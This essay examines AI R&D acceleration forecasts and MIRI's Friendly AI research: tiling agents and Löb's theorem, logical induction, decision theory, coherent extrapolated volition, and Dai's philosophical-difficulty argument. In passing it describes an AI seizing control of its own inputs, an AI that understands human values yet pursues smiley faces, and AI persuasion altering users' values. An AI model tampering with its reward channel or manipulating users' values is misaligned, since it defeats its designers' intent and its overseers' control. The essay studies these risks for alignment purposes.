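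In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker where success required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that codes very well but cannot tell which research is worth doing would still need people to direct it, which could delay the deadline for as long as the weakness lasts.

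### Does AI research already feed on itself?

The shortest forecasts depend on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, during which it saw internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark score about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, although human researchers were still in control.

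A pace that keeps increasing shortens the wait much more than a pace that doubles once. Suppose some level of ability was 24 years away at the old pace. At a steady double pace, it would take 12 years. If the pace is double now and keeps doubling every year, it would take a little over three. Someone who starts with a forecast close to the panel's could therefore end with one close to Kokotajlo's just by accepting that the acceleration will compound.

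Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains why the speed-up may be larger than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that AI improves through both better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

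progress in methods = √(labour × computing power).

If computing power stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the increase needed by now is perhaps tenfold, though she stresses that this figure is very uncertain. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

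Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This seems to support Cotra, but it is a very strong claim, because it means doing the same work in about 8% of the time, including checking the AI's mistakes. Staff may also have counted work they would never have bothered to do by hand. The polls are consistent with a large gain, but they are weak evidence for one as high as 12 times.

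The main difficulty is that outsiders cannot check the most important finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

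In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the findings as a sign that AI may be fully automating its own improvement within a year. He concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. METR's estimate also rose from at least 1.5 times in September to 1.9 in November, partly because it now includes more of the unreleased models.

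The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous curves are badly misleading, because AI does much worse on real research inside companies than on benchmarks, and the gap is growing. Some of the best data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with the 16 hours or more that METR had measured on its own tasks in the spring.

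Naam is right that the level is much lower, but the growth rate is less clear. He points out that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. At lower success rates, however, agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. By that measure, the horizon at least doubled in seven months. Doubling every seven months is slow compared with every four, but it would still turn three hours into a working year in under six years.

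The forecast depends heavily on how much AI already helps. In a simple model from the AI Futures Project, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo assumes that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the excess over one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If the speed-up is already tenfold, as Cotra thinks it may be for research labour as a whole, the same calculation gives about five months. If it is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, the result is nearly three years.

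### What this leaves for a Friendly AI project

Automated AI research could arrive within a year or two, and anyone planning a Friendly AI project should take that possibility seriously. The evidence does not justify confidence in it, though, because the strongest support is not public and the models still show poor judgement. It could also take 20 years or more, if benchmarks have exaggerated what AI can do or if human-level judgement needs a breakthrough. Such a long wait is less likely than the panel's median suggests, because past forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress.

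Halstead's figures imply only a 20% chance that the automated coder arrives after January 2035, which is discouraging for a project that needs ten more years. A slow takeoff could add some years after the coder arrives.

If a Friendly AI would still take 60 years on average, the earlier race calculation gives it a 29% chance of coming first when the average wait for the deadline is 24 years, and about a 6% chance when it is four years.

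## What had to be solved, and how far did the research get?

Nobody has a reliable figure to replace the 60-year average. The best evidence about how long the work might take is the list of problems MIRI wanted to solve and the progress researchers made on them.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's research agenda. They named four open problems in designing an AI that would reliably pursue whatever goal it had:

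- Trust in successors: how can an AI trust a smarter AI that it builds, when it cannot predict everything the smarter one will do?
- Logical uncertainty: what probability should an AI give to a fact that it could work out in principle but has not had time to work out?
- Decision theory: how should a program that will in fact do only one thing compare the results of its different options?
- Realistic world-models: how can an AI learn about a world that contains the AI itself?

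The agenda also covered value specification and the design of AIs that let their programmers correct them, but Soares and Fallenstein thought these four topics had more questions that people could already work on.

Yudkowsky thought most of the difficulty lay here too. In 2013 he discussed the institute's plans with three critics: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, records Yudkowsky's guess that getting the goal right would be 10% of the work, and building the rest of the AI so that the goal survived self-improvement would be the other 90%.

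Solving all four problems would still have left an unknown amount of work. Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely hand over to an early AI. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because other researchers were already working on it. They also thought that most of the work on a real system could not begin until somebody had a working design to study.

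MIRI's model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how an ideal program would search the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to search, but after Shannon, programmers knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of general intelligence. The comparison is less encouraging about timing, since Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 47 years after Shannon's paper.

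The problem of realistic world-models shows what such a description lacked. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate and favours the simplest ones that fit its observations. This learner is outside its environment and receives information through a fixed channel. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world and can tamper with that hardware, including the channel. Soares and Fallenstein warned that an agent that scores well on a measure derived from this ideal would probably seize control of its own inputs instead of doing what its designers meant to reward.

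Even a concrete goal, such as making diamonds, is hard to connect to an AI's model of the world. Its designers might define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the AI later switches to a model based on quantum physics, atoms may no longer be basic objects, and it will need a rule for finding diamonds in the new model.

### Why an AI cannot simply trust its successor

An AI cannot work out in advance what a smarter successor would do in every situation, so it has to judge the successor's way of reasoning instead. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a draft paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They looked for "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

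Suppose that an AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that is faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. The AI would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

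The AI can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. For the second, it needs to prove the following for every possible action a:

if T proves "a is safe", then a is safe.

This looks harmless, because the AI already relies on T for its own decisions. But it conflicts with Löb's theorem, a result from 1955 that applies to any theory at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a compact version. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P", and Prov(P) for the same claim expressed inside the theory. Then

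if T ⊢ (Prov(P) → P), then T ⊢ P.

A theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. So if the AI could prove the statement it needs for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including releasing a plague. If it could prove such a statement for every P, it could prove that 0 = 1.

The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if P is provable, then P". If we add to T the assumption that P is false, the enlarged theory can prove that T does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true. But if T does not prove P, then adding the denial of P to T cannot lead to a contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means that T contradicts the denial of P, and so T proves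 P.

If the successor shows the AI a proof that some action is safe, the AI can check the steps and reach the same conclusion. But it cannot trust, in advance, all the proofs it has not seen. Requiring a proof of safety for every change does not help, because the AI started with that rule.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that everything T0 proves is true, and so on. An AI that uses T5 can approve a successor that uses T4, but the fifth successor uses T0 and cannot approve a successor of its own. A line of a billion successors would have to start from a theory a billion levels up. Each AI would also be able to prove less than the one before, although the aim was for each to be more capable.

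This decline is not inevitable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions of an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. These results are about idealized provers and would need a lot more work before they applied to a machine with limited time and uncertain information. The paper also considers letting the second agent think but not act. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits, which would prevent the AI from improving them.

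Another approach replaces proof with probability. Paul Christiano, who attended a MIRI workshop in November 2012, developed it from work done there. The difficulty it addresses is easiest to see in a sentence that refers to itself:

The AI gives this sentence a probability below 50%.

Suppose an AI that knows its own probabilities exactly considers the sentence "The AI gives this sentence a probability below 50%." No probability it can give is consistent. If it gives the sentence less than 50%, the sentence is true and the AI should be certain of it. If it gives 50% or more, the sentence is false and its probability should be zero. But an AI that knows its own probabilities only to within a tiny error can settle on 50% and stay unsure which side of the line it is on. Yudkowsky thought this was representative of the kind of idea that might get around the obstacle. The AI has to give up exact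 self-knowledge, though, and the gain was limited. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the old difficulties carried over to the early probabilistic logics.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) continues work on the problem by dropping one of the assumptions that Löb's theorem requires. Its agents know only true things and have no contradictory beliefs, but they do not always know whether they know something. The theorem then no longer follows, which removes a barrier to an AI trusting its successor, though the AI would still need positive grounds for that trust.

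Demski and colleagues were looking for such grounds in 2025. They noted that Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But he had not shown, they added, that such agents would keep their properties over time. They sketched some basic results of this kind for agents that choose the option with the best expected outcome. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent follow the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. The sketches are progress on the right question, but they came about 12 years after the draft on tiling agents.

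Yudkowsky's remarks in 2013 are a reason not to treat those 12 years as a measure of how slow the whole project would be. He said that the obstacle was "not a big obstacle to AI", and that he had picked it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on. He thought it entirely possible that the final theory would use an approach in which the problem never came up. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had still assumed that the project would have to overcome it.

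*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also questioned whether a solution would be worth much. It argued that "logical certainty is an illusion" because an agent that relies on proof must still assume how likely different environments are, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than a statistical estimate. This objection holds for proofs that an action is safe, as in the simple example above, but not for the proofs Yudkowsky wanted, which would cover only the AI's reasoning.

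### Choosing between five dollars and ten

Löb's theorem also causes a problem in decision theory. A program that follows fixed rules will take exactly one action, but to choose well it has to work out what would happen if it took a different one.

Suppose that a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. Consider this statement:

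If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.

If the program found a proof of this statement and acted on it, it would take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So the statement is true if it is provable. The program can prove this by reasoning about its own code, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and the program takes the $5. *Achilles Heels* calls this kind of failure a spurious proof and warns that an agent that will defy proofs about its own actions runs into other problems.

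Soares and Fallenstein give a different example, in which a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that uses standard causal reasoning will defect, because its choice cannot physically affect the copy's. The copy runs the same code, so it defects too, and both get the worse outcome.

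Researchers made real progress on this problem. Soares and Fallenstein report that Mihaly Barasz and colleagues designed programs that read each other's code and cooperate in a single round, without letting a less cooperative program exploit them. In the simplest case, each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem, which also prevents an AI from trusting its successor, then implies that the statement is provable, so both programs cooperate.

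Proofs about exact code are still far from covering real situations. Soares and Fallenstein asked what counts as a copy when the other program is written in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time, but they had no satisfactory answer.

### A market in mathematical facts

MIRI's most admired result concerns logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, but not about an unfinished calculation. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact then follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a consequence to be at least as probable as the statement it follows from, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument applies to every other digit, so the reasoner must already know them all.

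Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, found a way to let a reasoner be unsure about mathematical statements. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. Roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount of money.

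Suppose a simple rule generates an endless series of provable statements, and the reasoner keeps pricing them at 90 cents. A trader can buy shares, wait for the proofs, and make ten cents a share forever. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such statements near $1, often long before seeing their proofs. The price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near ten cents for distant digits of π that no efficient trader can predict. If it stayed at six cents, a trader would make four cents a share on average.

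Many other useful properties follow from the same condition. A logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the long run. It learns what it currently believes without running into the paradoxes of self-reference, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The last property is relevant to an AI considering a smarter version of itself, although a logical inductor has beliefs but does not choose actions.

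Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm. Each day it combines the traders into one large trader, giving less money to those later in the list. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, whatever the truth turns out to be. These gains add up to less than $1.

The search always ends, so the algorithm is computable, but it works by brute force, testing possible lists of prices against every combination of true and false for the statements. For 100 statements there are about 10^30 combinations. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to check a single list of prices.

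A logical inductor's guarantees concern the long run, so faster hardware or a cleverer search would not be enough. Someone could replace its prices for the first million days with nonsense, and it would still satisfy the definition. But an AI deciding whether to rewrite itself needs good probabilities at the time of the decision. The algorithm also has no way to choose which questions are worth thinking about.

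Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compared it with Solomonoff's ideal learner. No computer can run that either, but its basic method of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. They hoped logical induction would also give engineers an ideal for judging practical systems. Specialists still think highly of it, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. But a practical approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal trustworthy, so a provably friendly AI would need another proof about the approximation.

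### Less than four years of full attention

MIRI spent less time on these problems than its long history suggests. According to its mission and strategy update of January 2024 (MIRI, 2024), the institute first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. He decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to the safety problem around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build communities of people who would work on such risks. Research on the four problems, called agent foundations, became its focus only in 2013.

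In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that about half of the research team's time would go to a new agenda on machine learning. The next year, a different programme, which needed much more engineering, became the main focus. Agent foundations was therefore the main research programme at full strength for about three and a half years.

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the engineering programme that began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. His verdict did not cover agent foundations. The agent-foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, but MIRI did not try to expand it.

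Money does not seem to have been the main constraint by then. In a funding update near the end of the year, MIRI (2024) put its annual spending in 2019–2023 at between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020), which comes to roughly $29 million to $36 million over the five years. These figures cover the whole organisation, including engineering and administration, so the theory cost considerably less. MIRI had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 and still expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

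By January 2024, MIRI thought it very unlikely that the field of AI safety would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It thought that researchers, including its own, had achieved little compared with what was needed, and that most people in the field were either working on something other than the central difficulties or assuming them away. MIRI prioritised policy and communications, aiming for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, and kept a smaller research programme. One member of staff, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote because she thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term.

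That judgement depended partly on how soon MIRI expected AGI. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected it in nine years. Someone who expected it in 50 years could agree with MIRI about the pace of research and still think there was time.

The judgement is hard to assess. Organisations seldom announce that their main work has been far too slow, which makes the admission more credible. But MIRI had also come to believe that only a halt could prevent disaster, and a hopeless view of the research strengthens the case for a halt. A commenter on the January update, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident about solving the problem quickly and was now probably overconfident about how hard it was.

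### What does slow progress show?

MIRI's record could mean that the problem needs many decades of work, which would be discouraging. It could also mean that these researchers were wrong for the job, or that hardly anybody had tried.

Another commenter on MIRI's update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem. Suppose that 15 people worked on it for ten years each, which makes 150 researcher-years. Suppose also that each researcher-year has the same chance of producing the solution. The chance that they would still have failed then depends on how much work the problem needs on average:

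| Average work needed | Chance of no solution after 150 researcher-years |
|---|---|
| 50 researcher-years | 5% |
| 500 researcher-years | 74% |
| 5,000 researcher-years | 97% |

The failure is good evidence that the problem is not easy, but it hardly helps to distinguish a hard problem from an extremely hard one. Someone who had thought the problem equally likely to need 500 or 5,000 researcher-years should now put the chance of 5,000 at about 57%. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the effort so far is small compared with the effort required.

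The commenter's guess may even overstate the effort, because many of those people shared the same background assumptions. If they were all looking in the same wrong place, 15 people count for little more than one. In the late 19th century, many physicists took absolute rest for granted and spent decades looking for the ether, which was supposed to carry light. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but never gave up the old notions of space and time. The commenter concluded that progress can look impossible for years and then come suddenly, as it did with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. That can happen, but people choose these examples because they succeeded, so they don't show how often a stuck field makes a breakthrough within a given decade.

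Critics questioned whether the institute had the right people for the problem. Karnofsky thought in 2013 that it was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant people. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for it. Yudkowsky replied that people outside the institute invented theories of Friendly AI without asking, as a computer security expert would, how those theories might fail. Karnofsky thought this was because they did not yet take the subject seriously, and he expected them to become more critical once they did.

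Logical induction suggests that MIRI's researchers were good enough. Five of them produced the result, and specialists still admire it eight years later. Their choice of problems is harder to defend. They picked problems that people could already work on, which is sensible in a new field, but we can therefore learn little from their successes or failures about the parts of the problem that nobody knew how to begin.

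Too little effort is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it is partly tied to the difficulty of the problem. Yudkowsky valued the Löbian obstacle so highly because other people could work on it, and such parts of the problem were extremely hard to find. If that is still true, a hundred new researchers would have trouble finding something useful to do. Yudkowsky also did not want a large public field because he could not imagine how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier.

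If the work can be divided, the number of researchers matters a lot. Suppose the theory needs 500 researcher-years on average and there are four years left. The chance of finishing it is about 11% with 15 researchers and 55% with 100. If the theory needs 5,000 researcher-years, the chance is only about 8% even with 100 researchers. These figures don't include the time needed to build the AI.

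## Can the philosophical questions be settled by a deadline?

Solving MIRI's four technical problems would help an AI keep its goal, but somebody would still have to choose the goal, and part of that choice is philosophical. The designers must say what people value and what the AI should do when people disagree or change their minds. They must also tell it how to treat unsettled questions, such as which minds matter morally.

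A goal that sounds scientific still raises these questions. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), a commenter suggested that the AI preserve humans as a genetic species, rather than rely on vague ideas like consciousness. Another asked how many genes a person could change through gene therapy before leaving the species. The goal would protect nothing if the AI allowed every change, but if it allowed none, people could never give themselves the ability to make their own vitamin C.

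### Letting the AI work it out

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should answer most of the philosophical questions itself. He distinguished what people ask for from what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had matured together. It would then act on the wishes they shared. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanatory web page, contrasts being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want to avoid, with pizza toppings, on which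 people might never agree. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

Yudkowsky expected some wishes to be unpredictable or contradictory, like those of someone who would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Others might be so far from people's present views that nobody alive could understand them. He thought the AI should need much stronger agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, he thought it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

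The designers still have to make philosophical choices, because to write the first version of the procedure they must decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI could use this version to work out what procedure people would prefer, so the first one would not have to be perfect. But he acknowledged that different starting points might lead to different answers.

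The designers also have to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would have started with all living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Infants are a harder case, because an AI that looked only at a six-month-old's mind might find no wish to become an ordinary adult. This was one reason he wanted to combine everyone's wishes instead of giving each person a separate AI-run world. He also thought a collective procedure could later hand control to individuals, but separate individuals would have no way to change the rules between them.

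The collective version allows a majority to mistreat a minority. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. But a judge might reject a good future because it looked shocking, much as most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

Even a fair-sounding way of combining people's wishes can go badly wrong. The Arbital page cited a model by Nick Bostrom in which representatives of different moral views bargain with one another. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that in Bostrom's original version, each representative has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Without a deal, everyone else can expect

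0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was fatal to the rule. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on rules for superintelligent AI, also warns that a coherent set of extrapolated values could still be alien or undesirable to people today. An AI that holds back when people disagree would offer no protection if the extrapolation produced a bad answer with complete agreement.

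### A subject with few finished problems

Dai doubted that any team could make choices like these safely. He wrote in 2013 that philosophers had often made progress but had fully solved almost no significant problems. Philosophers can leave a question open for another century, but an AI design contains many philosophical assumptions, some of which its designers may not notice, and a powerful AI could make them permanent.

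One commenter objected that people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody solves it. Galileo and Newton considered their work philosophy, and we now call it science. Dai replied that the problems that became science generally had solutions people could check by experiment or proof, and that the questions in a Friendly AI design did not seem to be like that. The commenter answered that nobody can tell in advance which problems will be easy. That is true, but a project with a deadline can't assume that its problems will be.

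Yudkowsky was more confident. He expected the answer to a hard philosophical problem to fit on a page once people had cleared away the confusion. He did not think the record of academic philosophers was much evidence about his own chances, because their approach to problems was completely different from his. Dai replied that a short answer can be very hard to find. For example, the question of whether P equals NP has a one-word answer, but it remains a famous open problem in computer science.

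Dai worried less that Yudkowsky would fail to solve a problem than that he would get it wrong and think he had solved it. Yudkowsky had often said that he had "solved metaethics", the question of what moral claims mean, but Dai found his solution unsatisfactory and wrote several posts explaining why. Dai also pointed to the inventors of Bayesian decision theory and of Solomonoff's ideal learner, who missed problems in their ideas that others later found. These were among the best ideas in the field, so a team could produce work just as good and still not have the final answer. The flaw Cederborg found is a more recent example of the same danger.

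A deadline makes this danger worse. According to Dai, nobody knows how to prove a philosophical answer, so people can only become confident in one slowly, by repeatedly trying and failing to find holes or a better alternative. He also thought that a project could eventually recruit a lot of technical talent, but that the world had much less untapped philosophical talent. For these reasons, he wanted work on values to start before work on stable self-improvement. He gave no figures for either group, but a participant in a later discussion guessed that only about 50 philosophers engaged with AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

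### How would a team know it had finished?

Carl Shulman, who did strategic research at MIRI, responded to the fear of false confidence by saying that he expected a well-run team to set very high standards of proof and to recognize the limits of its own abilities. It would abandon any line of research that it could not show was safe. One of the main reasons to keep the team small was so that it could stop such research.

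How much protection this gives depends on how often the team's review approves a wrong design. Suppose that a design has a 10% chance of resting on correct philosophical answers, and that the review always approves a correct design:

| Share of wrong designs that the review approves | Chance that the team approves its design | Chance that an approved design is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 36% |
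| 1% | 11% | 92% |

The stricter review is much safer, but it makes the team abandon its design 89% of the time. If Shulman's team met his standard, it would probably not release a disastrous AI, but it would probably not finish before the deadline either. Dai asked why the team should aim for proof if everyone could foresee that the team would not reach it.

It is also hard to know whether a review is strict enough. A commenter on Dai's earlier post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* suggested a method that publishers use, in which two proofreaders check the same book separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second caught half of the errors the first found, and so probably caught about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain.

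The estimate is reliable only if the readers tend to miss different errors. If they miss the same ones, they may agree almost perfectly and still leave many errors in the book. Philosophers who have read the same essays and work on the same team are likely to miss the same errors, and they will have no later chance to correct them.

Dai listed other reasons to doubt that a team would stop. Its members might be overconfident, or unwilling to abandon years of work or their identity as Friendly AI researchers. Even if the majority voted to give up, some members could leave and use what they had learned to build an AGI. Dai thought the best model for a remedy was cryptography, where dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's work, but he doubted that a Friendly AI organisation would have the resources for this. He noted that every reasonable safeguard people had suggested would at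 least double the resources needed and slow the project further relative to less careful rivals.

A member of MIRI's staff asked whether Dai would still prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. He should if each point makes the AI a little safer. But if the AI makes one wrong assumption permanent, the extra effort helps only if it happens to uncover that assumption.

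### Leaving the philosophy for later

Dai's case is strongest against a project that has to finish the philosophy before it turns on the AI. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he listed five ways in which things could go right:

- People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
- People learn to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI.
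- The AI learns to do philosophy from people or from simulations of them.
- Humanity stops technological progress some time after AI arrives but before colonizing space, then spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
- AIs remain correctable by their users, and enough users care about philosophy to solve the problems eventually.

The last two had made him slightly more optimistic, because they let people do most of the philosophy after the AI arrives. But he still thought each of the five was hard to reach without something going wrong.

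Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that people probably did not have to settle metaethics or decision theory before building human-level AI. They could build an AI that pursued the outcomes they would choose after thinking longer, or one that left them in control while they did the thinking. Since there are usually many ways to reach a goal, he saw no reason to think they all required the same impossible step.

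Dai answered that "remain in control" is hard to define, because a powerful AI will inevitably influence the choices people make. Christiano replied that people can often achieve something without being able to define it formally. This reply removes much of the case for finishing a theory first. Dai's other objection, about competition, is harder to answer. While careful people worked out how to stay in control, others with simpler values or shorter planning horizons would already be using the new AI, and the careful people would fall further behind with each advance.

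The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also thought the philosophy could wait. He was most hopeful about correctable AI, and expected overseers who cared about philosophy to ask the AI for help with the remaining problems. Dai objected that AI might speed up technology much more than philosophy, because companies have more reason to pay for technical ability. People would then have to make decisions about new technologies before they were wise enough to make them well. An AI might also change its users' values by persuading them, or even just by asking questions, and this damage might be permanent if it happened before anyone knew how to recognize it.

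Shah suspected that AI might narrow the gap instead, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and there may be a lot of room for improvement. He called the intuitions behind this extremely fragile and probably wrong. METR found in 2026 that AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is some evidence for Dai's side, especially since AI had improved so quickly at programming. But the finding is about current models, and Shah's plan depends on later ones.

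A limited AI would need even less philosophy. Arbital recommends that the first AGI do only a fairly simple task that removes the immediate danger, and treats CEV as a possible goal for a second AI. It advises this order especially if AGI is 20 years away or less. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, similarly recommends that when a philosophical question is open, designers choose an approach that depends on as few answers as possible, even if this means passing over some research that would have worked.

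The standard may also be lower than Dai's argument suggests. A commenter on his 2019 post distinguished solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future from solving them well enough for the best possible one. Dai accepted a significant chance that "well enough" would not be very hard, but he did not want to rely on it. He was right to be cautious. Still, a project that only needs to avoid irreversible mistakes has far fewer questions to settle before the deadline than one that must decide the whole future.

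### Do language models already know what people value?

Since Dai made his argument, AI has become much better at describing human values. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, people debated whether MIRI should now consider the problem easier. A language model learns a great deal from human writing about what people value, and can usually explain why a literal reading of someone's request would horrify them. Designers could perhaps use the model's judgements instead of writing a list of values.

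Language models are real progress on value specification. An AI that used coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would need a detailed picture of what people want before it could predict how their wishes would change, and a language model provides a rough version. But the model also learns people's disagreements. It can describe several views on whether a majority may overrule a minority, and the designers would still have to decide what the AI should do about the conflict.

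The main reply is that an AI can know what people value without being reliably moved by it. In 2004 Yudkowsky described an AI trained to make people smile that goes on to fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Such an AI could understand perfectly well that people would hate this and still do it, because its goal is smiles. Advocates of Friendly AI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. If Yudkowsky's 10% guess was right, even a complete solution to value specification would leave most of the project unfinished.

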